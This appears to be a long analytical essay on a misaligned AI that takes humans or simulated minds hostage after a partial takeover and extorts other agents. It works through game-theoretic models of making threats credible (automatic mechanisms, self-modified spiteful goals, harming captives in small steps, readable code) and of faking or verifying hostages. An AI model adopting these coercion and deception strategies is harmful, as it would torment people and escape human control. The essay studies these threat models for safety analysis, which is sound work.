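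Part of this disagreement is about what counts as death. Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death only if the person would still object on reflection. He agrees that a person is dead if nobody ever runs their scan, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run some scans would do so because it would take so few resources. The definition matters less for extortion, because an AI that can run a scan can make the resulting mind suffer whether or not the original person is dead. The AI would still have to convince the target of the extortion that the mind was real.

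If the target mainly cared about the survival of the species, the AI could hold a few people hostage instead of billions. Such a target might concede almost as much for ten thousand people as for eight billion, and the AI could gather ten thousand people very quickly. The hope of winning concessions could then prevent extinction while barely improving the average person's chance of survival. A target that cared about each person separately would concede far more for eight billion.

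The most serious problem for the option-value argument is that the AI could create new hostages. The argument relies on the fact that an AI can't undo killing everyone, but an AI with good records of human minds could create similar ones whenever a target appeared. If the target cared about these new minds as much as about the people now alive, the AI could kill everyone and still have equally valuable hostages later. It could not replace particular people, however, so hostage value protects existing humans only if some agent the AI might meet cares about them in particular.

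An aligned AI on Earth that had promised to protect humans would care in this way, but it is harder to see why aliens would. A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that aliens would have to be sad about the absence of humans in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. They might feel this way if they respected the wishes of whoever already exists, and Greenblatt thinks this kind of respect is fairly natural. If he is wrong, the hope of selling people to aliens gives the AI little reason to do more than keep good records.

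### Storage, captivity and harm

The hope of payment could lead an AI to put people in storage, keep them in decent captivity, or harm them. Storage would take the fewest resources. If the AI kept scans of people without running them, they wouldn't suffer, but they wouldn't be living either. It might choose storage simply because it didn't yet know who the buyer would be or what the buyer would want.

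Hostages would be kept in decent conditions only if the buyer cared how they lived before the trade and would offer more if they lived well. Even an AI that was somewhat fond of humans might not treat them well. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a weak preference for preserving people would mix with the AI's other preferences, so it would probably want to edit people before preserving them. Its hypothetical examples include an AI that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and one that puts digitized brains into a simulation where the first people to master it become permanent dictators. An AI that kept people only to trade them would have even less reason to care how they lived, unless it thought the buyer cared.

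An AI that preserved people would harm them only if it expected to gain more by threatening them than by selling them, and then either carried out a threat after a refusal or hurt some of them to show that it was serious. It could do this with living captives or with scans that it can run. Extinction would at least put existing people beyond the reach of such threats, so anyone who thinks torment is much worse than death has reason to be uneasy about arguments that an AI would keep people for their exchange value.

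Until the AI makes a demand, an observer would struggle to tell whether it plans to sell people or use them for extortion. A seller and an extortionist would build the same shelters and store the same scans. Good treatment is weak evidence of a plan to sell, because an extortionist can threaten to take away whatever comforts it has provided. Making many copies of each person looks more like preparation for extortion, but a seller might do that too if it hoped to find several buyers. The AI may also not have decided. Part of the value of keeping people is that it can wait to see whether the agent it meets would rather buy them or could be frightened into paying more.

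A demand backed by torture would clearly be extortion. "Pay or I delete them" is harder to classify, because the AI gave up perhaps a galaxy to spare these people, and the payment looks like a return on that investment. But by the time the buyer arrives, the demand has become a threat, as it did with the enslaved workers whom machines had replaced. The AI can no longer get the galaxy back, keeping the captives takes almost no resources, and the AI would gain next to nothing by deleting them.

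## What would make a threat against the hostages credible?

An AI that threatens hostages has no incentive to carry out the threat, either before the target refuses or after. Schelling treats this as the distinctive feature of such threats in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The AI does have an incentive to commit itself to the threat beforehand, because it never has to follow through if the threat works.

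### The two-stage game

The bargaining model took it as given that the target saw a 0.3 chance of harm if it refused. To see where such a number could come from, take the model's other figures and split the encounter into two stages. First the target pays or refuses, and then the AI harms the hostages or spares them. Leaving aside the 1 that the AI spends on holding the hostages, the outcomes are:

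| Target | AI | Result for the AI | Result for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | spares | +20 | −20 |
| pays | harms | +15 | −120 |
| refuses | spares | 0 | 0 |
| refuses | harms | −5 | −100 |

We can solve this game by starting with the AI's final choice. The AI does better by sparing the hostages whether the target has refused (0 rather than −5) or paid (20 rather than 15). A target that works this out will refuse, because it knows the hostages are safe whatever it does. The AI can work this out too, so it doesn't take hostages, which would only leave it 1 worse off.

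In another pair of plans, the AI will harm the hostages if the target refuses, and the target gives in. Here too, neither side would gain by changing its plan alone, but the outcome depends on a threat that the AI would drop if the target did refuse. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling's examples showed game theorists that they needed better methods for analyzing games played in sequence, which Reinhard Selten, David Kreps and Robert Wilson later developed. Those methods rule out empty threats like this one.

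Now suppose the AI can make itself unable to spare the hostages after a refusal. The target then has to choose between losing 20 and losing 100, so it pays. The AI benefits from giving up the option to spare them, ending up 19 better off after paying for upkeep. As in the bargaining model, the target needn't be certain that refusal would lead to harm. If it trusts that paying will keep the hostages safe, it will pay whenever it thinks the chance of harm after a refusal is above 0.2.

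### Reputation and harm in small steps

An AI might carry out a threat to impress later targets. Losing 5 now is worthwhile if it raises one later target's chance of conceding 20 by more than 25 percentage points, or each of ten later targets' chances by more than 2.5 points. But after a partial takeover, only two or three other powerful agents might be left, and if everyone knows which of them is the last target, the argument from the two-stage game applies again. The AI gains nothing by harming hostages after the last target refuses, so that target refuses whatever happened before. The AI then has no reason to impress it, so the second-to-last target also refuses, and so on back to the first. This reasoning fails if the targets don't know how many more there will be, or suspect that this particular AI likes carrying out threats.

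Leskelä's survey of how AIs might bind themselves, *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, adds that when the stakes keep rising, reputation is a poor guide to whether an agent will keep its word. Most agents would keep their word while little was at stake, whatever they intended to do later. And as it becomes possible to wipe out competitors, each agent expects fewer future dealings in which a reputation would help.

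The AI can also build a reputation with the target it is already threatening. Schelling suggests splitting a large threat into a series of smaller ones, so that the threatener can carry out the first few to show that it will carry out the rest. Suppose the AI threatens to starve its fifty million hostages one million at a time. If its loss from carrying out the full threat divides evenly, it loses 0.1 at each step instead of 5 all at once. Carrying out the first step is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting the 20 by more than half a percentage point, and the AI still has forty-nine million hostages to bargain with.

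A harm that grows over time works in a similar way. In Schelling's example, which is uncomfortably close to the data-centre story, cutting off the food supply might make the other side submit when it might not believe a threat of violent death. The threatener acts at the start, when the harm is still minor. After that, it only has to do nothing, and the other side has to decide whether to let the harm grow.

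Targets can also defy a threat in small steps. If the AI threatens to kill all fifty million hostages unless the target stops building data centres, the target could add a few racks of hardware a week, and no single addition would seem to justify killing them.

One inference from Schelling's argument is that an AI could still use its hostages to bargain after making them suffer, but not after killing them. Suppose the AI loses 5 by killing its hostages, and 4 of that is their value for further bargaining. It might then lose only 1 by hurting them without killing them, and it could repeat its demand the next day. The target could no longer dismiss the threat by arguing that the AI has nothing to gain after a refusal, because the AI could still hope to get what it demanded. An AI that wanted to be believed would therefore have a reason to threaten suffering instead of death, apart from any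 wish to make the threat more frightening.

### Automatic systems and altered goals

The AI could put the food depots under the control of a simple machine that opens them only when the hardware arrives, and then destroy its own means of overriding the machine. Schelling compares this kind of commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who could still have prevented an accident. Once the AI can't override the machine, only the target can prevent the harm. The machine must have no loopholes, because both sides would prefer to undo the threat after a refusal, and a target that can see a way for the AI to back out has less reason to comply.

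The machine doesn't have to be very reliable, though. If the target thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will starve people after a refusal, and a 30 per cent chance that it will malfunction and starve them even if the target pays, the credibility of the threat is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, three times what the AI needs in the example.

The Soviet Union built something like this, usually known as Dead Hand. If the system detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch. Leskelä notes that the Soviets hardly mentioned the system to outsiders, which is odd because a system can't deter people who don't know about it.

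In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, with Russia threatening NATO countries that might help. Participants read either a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat under human control, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system. Explicit threats were more credible than vague ones. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made threats more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. One might have expected a larger effect, because in theory automation removes the threatener's temptation to back down, but perhaps people assume that whoever switches on such a system can also switch it off.

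Instead of building a machine, the AI could change what it wants. If it gave itself a strong desire to harm hostages whenever a target refused, K would become negative and it would carry out the threat willingly. It would have to make the new desire conditional on refusal, since an AI that simply enjoyed harming people would have no reason to stop after payment. (Such spiteful preferences might also arise without anyone choosing them.)

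The target would still have to believe the change was real. Baumann discusses the reverse case, in which a potential victim changes its goals to protect itself but the threatener thinks the change is a ruse. He suggests that advanced AIs might be able to check by running faithful simulations of each other. He also points out that an agent with changed goals may want to change them again, unless it cares about keeping the new ones.

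A less drastic option is to hand the hostages to a delegate with different goals. Schelling mentions an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further losses. A misaligned AI could build another AI as the delegate, but Leskelä observes that a delegate as complicated as its principal may be no easier for outsiders to understand.

### Programs that read each other's code

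If two AIs could read each other's source code, each could make its behaviour depend on what it found there. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In a program game, each player submits a program, each program reads the other, and then both act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different one.

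The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In an ordinary one-off game, both defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) explains Tennenholtz's version, in which each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. LaVictoire et al. (2014) trace the idea back to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

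The same trick works for extortion. Suppose the two sides submit these programs:

- *Extort* (the misaligned AI): if the target's program is *Yield*, spare the hostages. Otherwise harm them.
- *Yield* (the target): if the AI's program is *Extort*, pay. Otherwise refuse.

The target pays 20 and the hostages live. The target would lose at least 100 by submitting any other program, and if the AI submitted anything else, *Yield* would refuse and the AI would get nothing, so this is an equilibrium. It avoids the problem with the two-stage game because *Extort* contains no step for reconsidering after a refusal. The target also gets its assurance, since it can read that *Extort* spares the hostages after payment.

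However, it is also an equilibrium for the target's program to always refuse and the AI's program to always spare the hostages. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for program games. Results of this kind show that a huge range of outcomes can be stable, as long as each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In the hostage example, a target that pays nothing loses at most 100, so that range includes every ransom from 0 to 100. Readable code would let each side prove what it will do, but it would not determine which of these bargains they choose. If the AI submits *Extort* and the target submits a program that always refuses, the hostages starve.

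Programs that look for exact copies are also brittle. If the target's version of *Yield* contained one extra space, *Extort* would harm the hostages even though the target was about to give in. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so that programs that act the same are treated the same.

Peaceful agreements can use the same mechanism. The misaligned AI could submit a program that releases everyone if the target's program commits the target to never attacking the AI's data centres, and the target could submit one that keeps this commitment only if everyone is released. Neither would have to trust the other's good intentions. Anything that makes extortion easier to enforce in this way therefore also gives the AI an alternative to extortion. However, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program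 Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that AIs able to read each other's code can still end up committed to incompatible demands.

### Would paying save the hostages?

A target that fully believes the threat may still refuse if it expects the AI to harm the hostages anyway or to make another demand later. *The Art of Coercion*, a study of how states threaten each other, cites estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time. The book argues that theorists have focused too much on whether targets believe threats and too little on whether targets think that giving in will help. In its study of attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from developing nuclear weapons, targets conceded when assurances became more believable, rather than when threats did. Four cases are a small sample, but Libya's shows why a target may doubt assurances.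 Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking assurances from the United States and Britain, and eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow him.

The two-stage game makes assurance look easy because it leaves out the hostages' upkeep. In the game, the AI spares the hostages after payment because harming them would lower its payoff by 5. But once the AI has its hardware, it no longer has much reason to feed fifty million people, and it may want their land. If so, sparing them lowers its payoff every day, while the threat only had to be believable until the target paid. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a forum post on Schelling, makes the general point that the threatener never carries out a successful threat but does have to keep a successful promise.

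The AI also has an obvious reason to ask again. Suppose that after each payment there is a probability p that the same demand returns, and that the target would pay every time. Its expected total loss is

20 + 20p + 20p² + … = 20 / (1 − p)

If refusing means an expected loss of 30, as in the original example, the target should refuse once p exceeds one third. If refusing is certain to bring the full loss of 100, the target should refuse only once p exceeds 0.8. So a more credible threat can make up for a weak assurance, but only up to a point.

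A misaligned AI's strength makes its promises harder to trust. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes threats more believable and assurances less so, because a stronger challenger can more easily demand more later. They asked American citizens to imagine a confrontation with China. When China was more powerful, participants found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible, and a record of restraint after earlier disputes made its assurances more believable. A misaligned AI that had just seized a region by force would have no such record, and the ransom, a fifth of the target's data centres, would make it stronger in any later dispute.

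Actions that make the AI's threat believable can also undermine its promise to spare the hostages if the target concedes. Cebul and colleagues discuss Abrahms's argument that terrorists face this problem, because extreme violence leads governments to assume that they have extreme aims. An AI that had starved one million of its fifty million hostages to show that it was serious would find it harder to convince the target that the rest would be safe. Conceding also shows the AI how much the target is prepared to give up. And if another misaligned AI can reach the same hostages, conceding to the first may not protect them.

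The best assurance would be to release the hostages, but neither side would want to go first. Schelling's solution is to exchange in small parts, so that each side risks only one instalment at a time. The AI could release a million people for each fiftieth of the hardware. This might work quite well, provided that no instalment made the AI strong enough to take the rest by force. It works much less well for simulated minds, because the AI could hand over a file and keep a copy, and the target would have no obvious way of finding out.

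Unlike hostages who are killed, hostages who survive torment can also be used for another demand. This makes a threat of suffering more credible, but it also makes it harder to promise that the suffering will end.

### Would AIs commit better than humans?

Leskelä doubts that AIs built by anything like current methods could easily make their commitments credible by showing each other their code, which is what people usually imagine when they expect AIs to be good at commitment. Their behaviour would come from enormous neural networks that might be as hard to read as human brains. Leskelä points out that researchers still can't fully explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. Humans might even have an advantage, because they share an evolutionary history and have adapted to judging one another, whereas AIs from different developers might be very unlike each other.

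Running a copy of the AI to see what it does after a refusal might be more practical than interpreting it. But the copy might recognize the test and behave differently, and the target would still need to know that it had the right copy. Comparing two files can show that they are identical, but not that either controls the guards at the food depots. Chips can sign a record of the software they have loaded, but here the AI would have physical possession of the chips. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave such problems to future work, and assume for their proofs that players can read each other's code exactly. Leskelä adds that an AI could secretly arrange something in the outside world that would defeat the commitment, then redesign itself to be perfectly readable.

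Even a genuine commitment might not last. *Law-Following AI 3*, a forum post on AI policy, argues that before artificial general intelligence arrives, it may be hard to make credible commitments about what anyone will do afterwards, because AIs that serve their users' intentions would by default have incentives to break the law. A misaligned AI that keeps improving itself would have a similar problem every time it built a successor. To believe its promise that no later version would harm the hostages, the target would have to predict how a system that doesn't exist yet would behave.

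AIs might overcome some of these difficulties by jointly building a much more capable arbitrator to check what each of them intends. Leskelä thinks this would help trade more than extortion, since a target has little reason to help verify a threat against itself. That seems right for anything that needs the target's cooperation, but Leskelä also notes that simple destructive mechanisms are an exception. The machine at the food depots has to do only one thing, and the AI can broadcast pictures of it to everyone, whereas a promise to look after fifty million people indefinitely is much harder to build into a machine.

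In the example, the threat needed a credibility of only 0.2. An AI might reach that without any advanced method of commitment, as long as the target trusted it to spare the hostages once its demands were met. Better verification would probably strengthen that promise more than the threat, but Leskelä suggests that such verification might come late. Early AIs could be poor at commitment despite being superhuman at other things, and only their successors, redesigned to be easier to interpret, would be able to prove what they were going to do.

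## Could anyone verify that the hostages exist and how they are treated?

A target can be sure that an AI keeps its word and still doubt that it has any hostages. Let e be the chance that the hostages are real and as the AI describes them. If they aren't, refusing does no harm, so the target should pay only if

C < e(q − r)H

In the original example, the target loses 20 by paying and expects to lose 30 by refusing, so it should pay only if e is above two thirds. If the target were certain that the AI would harm the hostages after a refusal and spare them after payment, it should pay whenever e is above one fifth.

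Several small doubts can together be enough to make the target refuse. Suppose the AI claims to hold simulated copies of real people, and the target is 90 per cent sure of each of four claims: that the copies are running, that there are as many as the AI says, that they are copies of the people it names, and that they feel anything. If the doubts are independent and the threat is empty when any one claim is false, e is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is just low enough for the target to refuse. How the AI treats its captives also matters, mainly as evidence about q and r.

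| What the target wants to know | What the AI could offer | How the AI could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| The captives are alive | live video, answers to new questions | generated video, answers from a brain scan |
| There are as many as it says | inspections of a random sample, signs of heat and food | the same people under several names, heaters |
| They are the people it names | private memories, DNA | memories from a scan, cells grown from a dead captive |
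| It is harming or sparing them | surprise visits, private interviews | good conditions during visits, coached captives |
| Digital captives feel something | the program, with proof that it ran | a program that only acts like a person |

The few authors who discuss the hostage scenario hardly mention inspection. The methods in this section come from human kidnappings, statistics and cryptography, so applying them to an AI is an inference.

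### Proof of life

Nancy Guthrie, aged 84, disappeared from her home in Arizona in early 2026. OPB's *Nancy Guthrie search enters its second week as a purported deadline looms* (2026) reports that her daughter asked whoever had taken her to prove "that she is alive, and that you have her". These are separate facts, and the family had reason to doubt both. New Hampshire Public Radio's *How the use of AI and 'deepfakes' plays a role* (2026) reports that several people had claimed in ransom notes to be holding her. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the writer of one note promised to release her within 12 hours of payment, but that according to a second note she had died shortly after her abduction.

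A grainy photograph used to be enough to show that a captive was alive. Investigators can no longer trust even a video, because AI can make one that looks real, according to the head of the FBI's Phoenix office, quoted in Ortutay and White's *Savannah Guthrie's demand for mom's 'proof of life' is complicated* (2026). Cruder methods also work, and the FBI's notice *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who alter photos from social media. They sometimes send the photos in timed messages, so that relatives have little chance to notice a missing scar or tattoo. Axios' *AI-generated kidnapping scams are coming, FBI warns* (2025) presented the notice as a warning about AI-generated images, but the notice mentions only altered ones.

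Negotiators also ask questions that only the hostage could answer. Hostage International's guide for families, *Coping During a Kidnapping* (2019), explains that a correct answer helps confirm that the negotiators are talking to the right people and that the hostage is still alive. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Abduction, kidnapping and hostage situations* (2025) suggests having aid agency staff write down such questions in advance. But an AI that had scanned a captive's brain could answer all these questions, and supply the family's secret code word, long after the captive had died. A correct answer would then show only that the AI had once had access to that person.

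Even genuine proof of life goes out of date. Security Magazine points out that a hostage video shows that someone was alive when it was filmed, but not what is likely to happen to them.

People who fake kidnappings often give themselves away by hurrying. Humanitarian Outcomes lists some of the signs: the caller tries to keep the family on the phone, stops them from contacting the supposed victim, and quickly lowers the ransom. The caller has to hurry because the victim might phone home. An AI that controlled all communication out of a region could wait as long as a real hostage-taker, and it would need fewer resources because it would have no hostages to feed.

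### Inspections and samples

The target would learn more by sending its own probes, and it wouldn't need many. Suppose the AI claims to have fifty million captives, and the target wants to be 95 per cent sure that at least 90 per cent of them exist. It picks names at random from the AI's list and inspects those people. If fewer than 90 per cent of the captives existed, the chance that n inspections would all succeed would be less than 0.9ⁿ. The target wants this to be no more than 0.05, so it needs

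n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

Twenty-nine successful inspections are therefore enough. If the target allows one failure, it needs 46 inspections. To be equally sure that 99 per cent of the captives exist, it needs 299 without a failure. The size of the population hardly matters, so 29 would also be enough for eight billion people. The calculation shows only that an AI with too few captives would pass less than one time in twenty, so a target that began by thinking a bluff very likely should inspect more people.

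The AI could cheat by showing the same few thousand people repeatedly, with altered faces and new names. To make this harder, the target could insist on a complete list of names and locations beforehand, draw the sample with random numbers that the AI can't predict, and inspect all 29 people at the same moment. Checking the list against an old census would stop the AI from inventing people. Better still, the AI could release the 29 and let the target examine them at home, since it would still have almost as many hostages as before.

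It is harder to sample how the AI treats people. A visit only shows how captives live while the visitors are there, and the captives may say whatever they think will keep their families safe. The AI also has good reasons to keep probes out, since a probe that can find the hostages can guide a rescue. If it lets probes in, the target has to worry that a more capable AI has taken control of the probes' sensors.

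From further away, the target could look for body heat. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, so fifty million people would give off about five gigawatts, but this is tiny compared with the sunlight falling on any region large enough to house them. Food is easier to track. At 2,000 kilocalories each, they would need the equivalent of about 30,000 tonnes of grain a day, which the AI would have to grow and deliver. It could fake body heat with heaters and deliveries with empty lorries, but faking harvests, sewage and lit windows for years might take nearly as much effort as keeping people alive. Remote sensing would therefore be fairly good at detecting that the hostages had been killed, but much worse at detecting torture, because tortured hostages would give off as much heat and need as much food as before.

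### Proof that a program ran

Sampling doesn't work for minds that exist only as software, because if the target picks 29 names from a list of fifty million simulated people, the AI can start those 29 programs after they are picked. But the AI can also threaten to harm simulated people it hasn't created yet. To assess that threat, the target needs to know whether the AI could run them, which depends on its hardware and the quality of its scans.

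Cryptography can help prove that a computation took place. The AI publishes a short digital fingerprint of a program and its starting data, runs the program, and attaches a proof that the result is correct. The target can check this proof much faster than it could repeat the run. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the data except that the claim is true, so the AI could prove it had run someone's scan without handing the scan over. Producing such a proof currently takes many times more computation than the run itself.

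The proof shows that someone ran the program correctly and got this result. It doesn't show how many times they ran it, because a million identical runs would give the same result as one. The target could check the number of runs by supplying a new random number for each. But it still couldn't tell whether the data came from a real person's brain unless it already had a reliable record of that brain. Such a proof also can't show that the program was conscious.

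The AI also cannot use a proof of this kind to show that it has left its other copies alone, because it would have to account for all its hardware. It could also hide a mind from inspectors with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

If the target demands proof of torture, the AI has to actually torture the simulated mind to produce it. The target could instead ask for proof that the AI had run the same mind through a pleasant afternoon, and learn just as much about what the AI is able to do.

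### Whether digital hostages feel anything

In the forum reply that questioned how likely AIs are to blackmail each other, the writer also argued that if the hostages were simulations, the misaligned AI would have to solve the hard problem of consciousness (why any physical process comes with experience) and prove its solution to the target. Without that proof, the target wouldn't know that there was anyone to save.

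The AI doesn't need this much, because the target can act on a probability. If the target thinks there is an even chance that the simulations feel anything, it expects to lose 15 by refusing in the original example, so it won't give up 20 to comply. But if the credibility of the threat, q − r, rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected loss rises to 30, and the target should comply despite its doubts.

Uncertainty about consciousness might spare some digital minds. A program that only acts like a suffering person might need much less hardware than a full brain simulation, and if the target can't tell them apart, the AI has a reason to run that program instead. But if the target is known to ignore simulated suffering, the AI has a reason to use living people. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an essay in favour of discussing s-risks openly, makes a similar point about human politicians by imagining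 someone who threatens the president of the United States with the torture of 10⁵⁰ simulated beings. The president goes back to work, and would pay attention only to an identifiable American victim who might affect the next election.

### Ever larger claims

An aligned AI that multiplied probabilities by numbers of victims would be easier to threaten than the president. Suppose it would meet the demand only if it expected this to save at least a million people from torture. The misaligned AI claims that it will torture ten million simulated people, and the aligned AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this is true. The expected number of victims is 100,000, so the aligned AI refuses. The misaligned AI then raises the number to ten billion. Even if the aligned AI now gives the claim only a 0.1 per cent chance, the expected number of victims is ten million, so it meets the demand.

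The AI can always claim enough hostages to outweigh the target's doubt, unless the target's belief in the claim falls at least as fast as the claimed number rises. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

In Stuart Armstrong's puzzle about the confined AI, a larger number can also make the keeper more afraid for himself. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI has made a million copies of him. On one view, the chance that he is a copy is also about 1 per cent. On another, he should give more weight to possibilities that contain more people in his position, which raises the chance to

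(0.01 × 1,000,000) / (0.01 × 1,000,001 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9999

A keeper who reasons in the second way is vulnerable to a version of Pascal's mugging, because a much less plausible claim about many more copies would frighten him even more.

People discussing the puzzle objected that an AI which knew its keeper only through a text terminal could hardly copy him accurately, and that a computer in a box can hold only so many copies. The limit on copies also helps the target in the hostage scenario. The target probably has some idea of how much hardware and energy the misaligned AI controls, and so how many minds it could run. It can ignore larger claims unless the AI says it will build more hardware later or knows some physics the target doesn't. In that case the target has to decide how likely the claim is to be true, and philosophers disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

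### Bluffing and visible harm

A target that can't verify the AI's claims has less reason to give in, but the AI also has less reason to hold real hostages. In the bargaining model, the AI lost 1 by holding hostages and 5 if it carried out its threat, so it needed about 12 per cent of targets to give in. An AI that only pretends to have hostages avoids both losses, so it gains if even one target gives in, unless exposure would damage its reputation.

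If no one can verify that the hostages exist, people who are still free benefit, because the AI can bluff without capturing anyone. But this is much worse for people who are already captive, because the AI could let them die, save the resources it uses to keep them alive, and still demand ransom for them.

An AI with real hostages might also harm some of them to show that it isn't bluffing. Suppose the target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the hostages are real, so it expects to lose 15 by refusing. The AI then kills one million of its fifty million captives in front of the target's probes. If this makes the target 90 per cent sure that the others are real, its expected loss from refusing rises to about 26, and it hands over the 20. As in the earlier case of starving hostages a million at a time, the AI loses only 0.1 from the killings, but they make its promise to spare the rest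 harder to believe.

Releasing a million people would prove that the AI had hostages at least as well as harming them would, and the people released could describe how it had treated them. But it wouldn't show that the AI was willing to hurt anyone. A target that only doubts whether the hostages exist should therefore say so and ask for releases, so that the AI can prove it has them without harming anyone.

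The AI has the most reason to hurt people publicly when it can easily fake signs of life but not signs of harm. If it could fake both perfectly, hurting people would not make its claims more credible.

### When would both sides reveal what they know?

One might expect an AI with real hostages to prove that it has them whenever it can. If other AIs with hostages could prove it, a target would suspect that an AI offering no proof was bluffing, so only bluffers would offer none. Economists call this unravelling.

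*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of how verification can fail. Two countries are close to war over territory. The first offers to divide it, but doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let in inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the first country could then attack there. If the first country thinks its rival is probably weak, it makes an offer that a strong rival rejects, and they fight a war that inspections might have prevented. A misaligned AI has the same problem if inspectors who count its hostages also learn where to send a rescue.

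DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side commits to revealing what it knows only if the other has committed to revealing its own information and carrying out an agreed plan. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove that such commitments can support any feasible outcome in which each side expects at least as much as it could get while being punished, including all those that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off.

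In the hostage example, suppose the hostages are real but the target thinks there is only an even chance that they are, so it refuses to accept a loss of 20 to free them. The AI then expects to lose 1.5, and the target's true expected loss is 30. If the AI could prove that the hostages exist, both would do better by exchanging them for half the hardware, and the target would lose only 10. The AI would reveal where the hostages are only if the target had committed not to attempt a rescue, and the target would reveal how much it cares about them only if the AI had committed not to demand more.

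To make this practical, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what each side's commitment allowed. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that present-day AIs and human institutions lack the transparency and the ability to commit that their model requires.

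Their model also assumes that players can withhold evidence but never fake it, and a target would doubt that assumption. The box might show what the AI believes about its hostages, which could be better evidence than anything the AI let a probe see. But the AI could have edited its memory before making the copy.

A target might be better off if it had no way to prove how much it cares. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where anyone who learns another party's private information can leave that party no better off than if it had refused to deal. It finds that, in some equilibria, being able to disclose hard evidence makes the party with the private information worse off. In the hostage example, an AI that learned that the target would pay up to 30 could demand almost 30. And if targets that didn't care about the hostages could prove it, the AI could infer that a target that offered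 no proof probably did care.

Even when conditional disclosure works, the agreement only has to leave both sides better off than they would be without one, given that the AI already has hostages. In the example, the AI gets half the hardware, whereas a sceptical target would have given it nothing. An AI that expected to be able to prove its claims would therefore have more reason to take hostages in the first place.

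## Would a policy of refusing to pay remove the reason to take hostages?

If a misaligned AI could tell in advance that its target would never pay, it would gain nothing by taking hostages to extort the target. The target would also lose nothing, because it would never have to refuse an actual demand. A policy of refusal could therefore protect people without a rescue or a counter-threat, provided that the AI learned of the policy and believed it before acting.

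In the bargaining model, the AI gains 20 if the target pays, spends 1 on holding the hostages, and loses 5 if it carries out the threat, which it does after three refusals in ten. If half of all targets pay, it expects to gain 8.25 from each threat. If one in ten pays, it expects to lose 0.35, and if none do, it expects to lose 2.5. So the target could pay one demand in ten, picked at random, and the AI would still have no reason to threaten it. But that leaves little room for error, since an AI that valued the hardware at 30 instead of 20 would gain from threats once the chance of payment passed 8 per cent.

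An AI that has committed itself to carrying out every threat is easier to deter, because it loses the full 5 each time a target refuses. A threat is then worth making only if 20y − 5(1 − y) > 1, so more than 24 per cent of targets must pay. But if this AI takes hostages anyway, a target that refuses loses the full 100.

### When the AI guesses wrong

Suppose half of all targets always pay and half always refuse, and the AI can guess which kind it is facing with 80 per cent accuracy. Of the targets that look like refusers, one in five would pay. In the original example, threats are worthwhile for the AI if only about 12 per cent of targets pay, so it threatens them all. Refusing therefore doesn't protect the refusers, and each expects to lose 30 when it could have paid 20.

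With 95 per cent accuracy, only one in twenty apparent refusers would pay, so the AI leaves them alone. It threatens a real refuser only when it mistakes the refuser for a payer, and the refuser's expected loss falls to 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. The AI stops threatening apparent refusers once its accuracy reaches about 88 per cent. If nine in ten targets pay, its accuracy has to reach about 98.6 per cent, because more of the apparent refusers are misread payers. A policy of refusing therefore gives a lone refuser much less protection when other agents usually give in.

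Refusing can also lead to large losses if the AI committed itself before it knew the target's policy. If it has already built the machine that controls the food depots and destroyed the override, the target can pay 20 or lose 100, and no policy can undo the AI's commitment. Suppose that a share u of AIs make binding threats whatever the target's policy is, and that the rest make them only to targets that pay. A target that always pays loses 20, and one that always refuses loses 100u on average, so refusing is the better policy only if u is below one fifth.

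### Choosing a policy instead of an act

A target that waits to decide until the AI has hostages will often find that giving in is the better option. If the AI can predict this, the target's earlier declarations that it would never give in will not deter the AI. Yudkowsky and others who work on decision theory reply that a rational agent should choose a policy for every situation, rather than decide one act at a time, and should take into account how others will behave if they predict that policy. In their view, such an agent doesn't give in to threats, because a policy of giving in attracts them.

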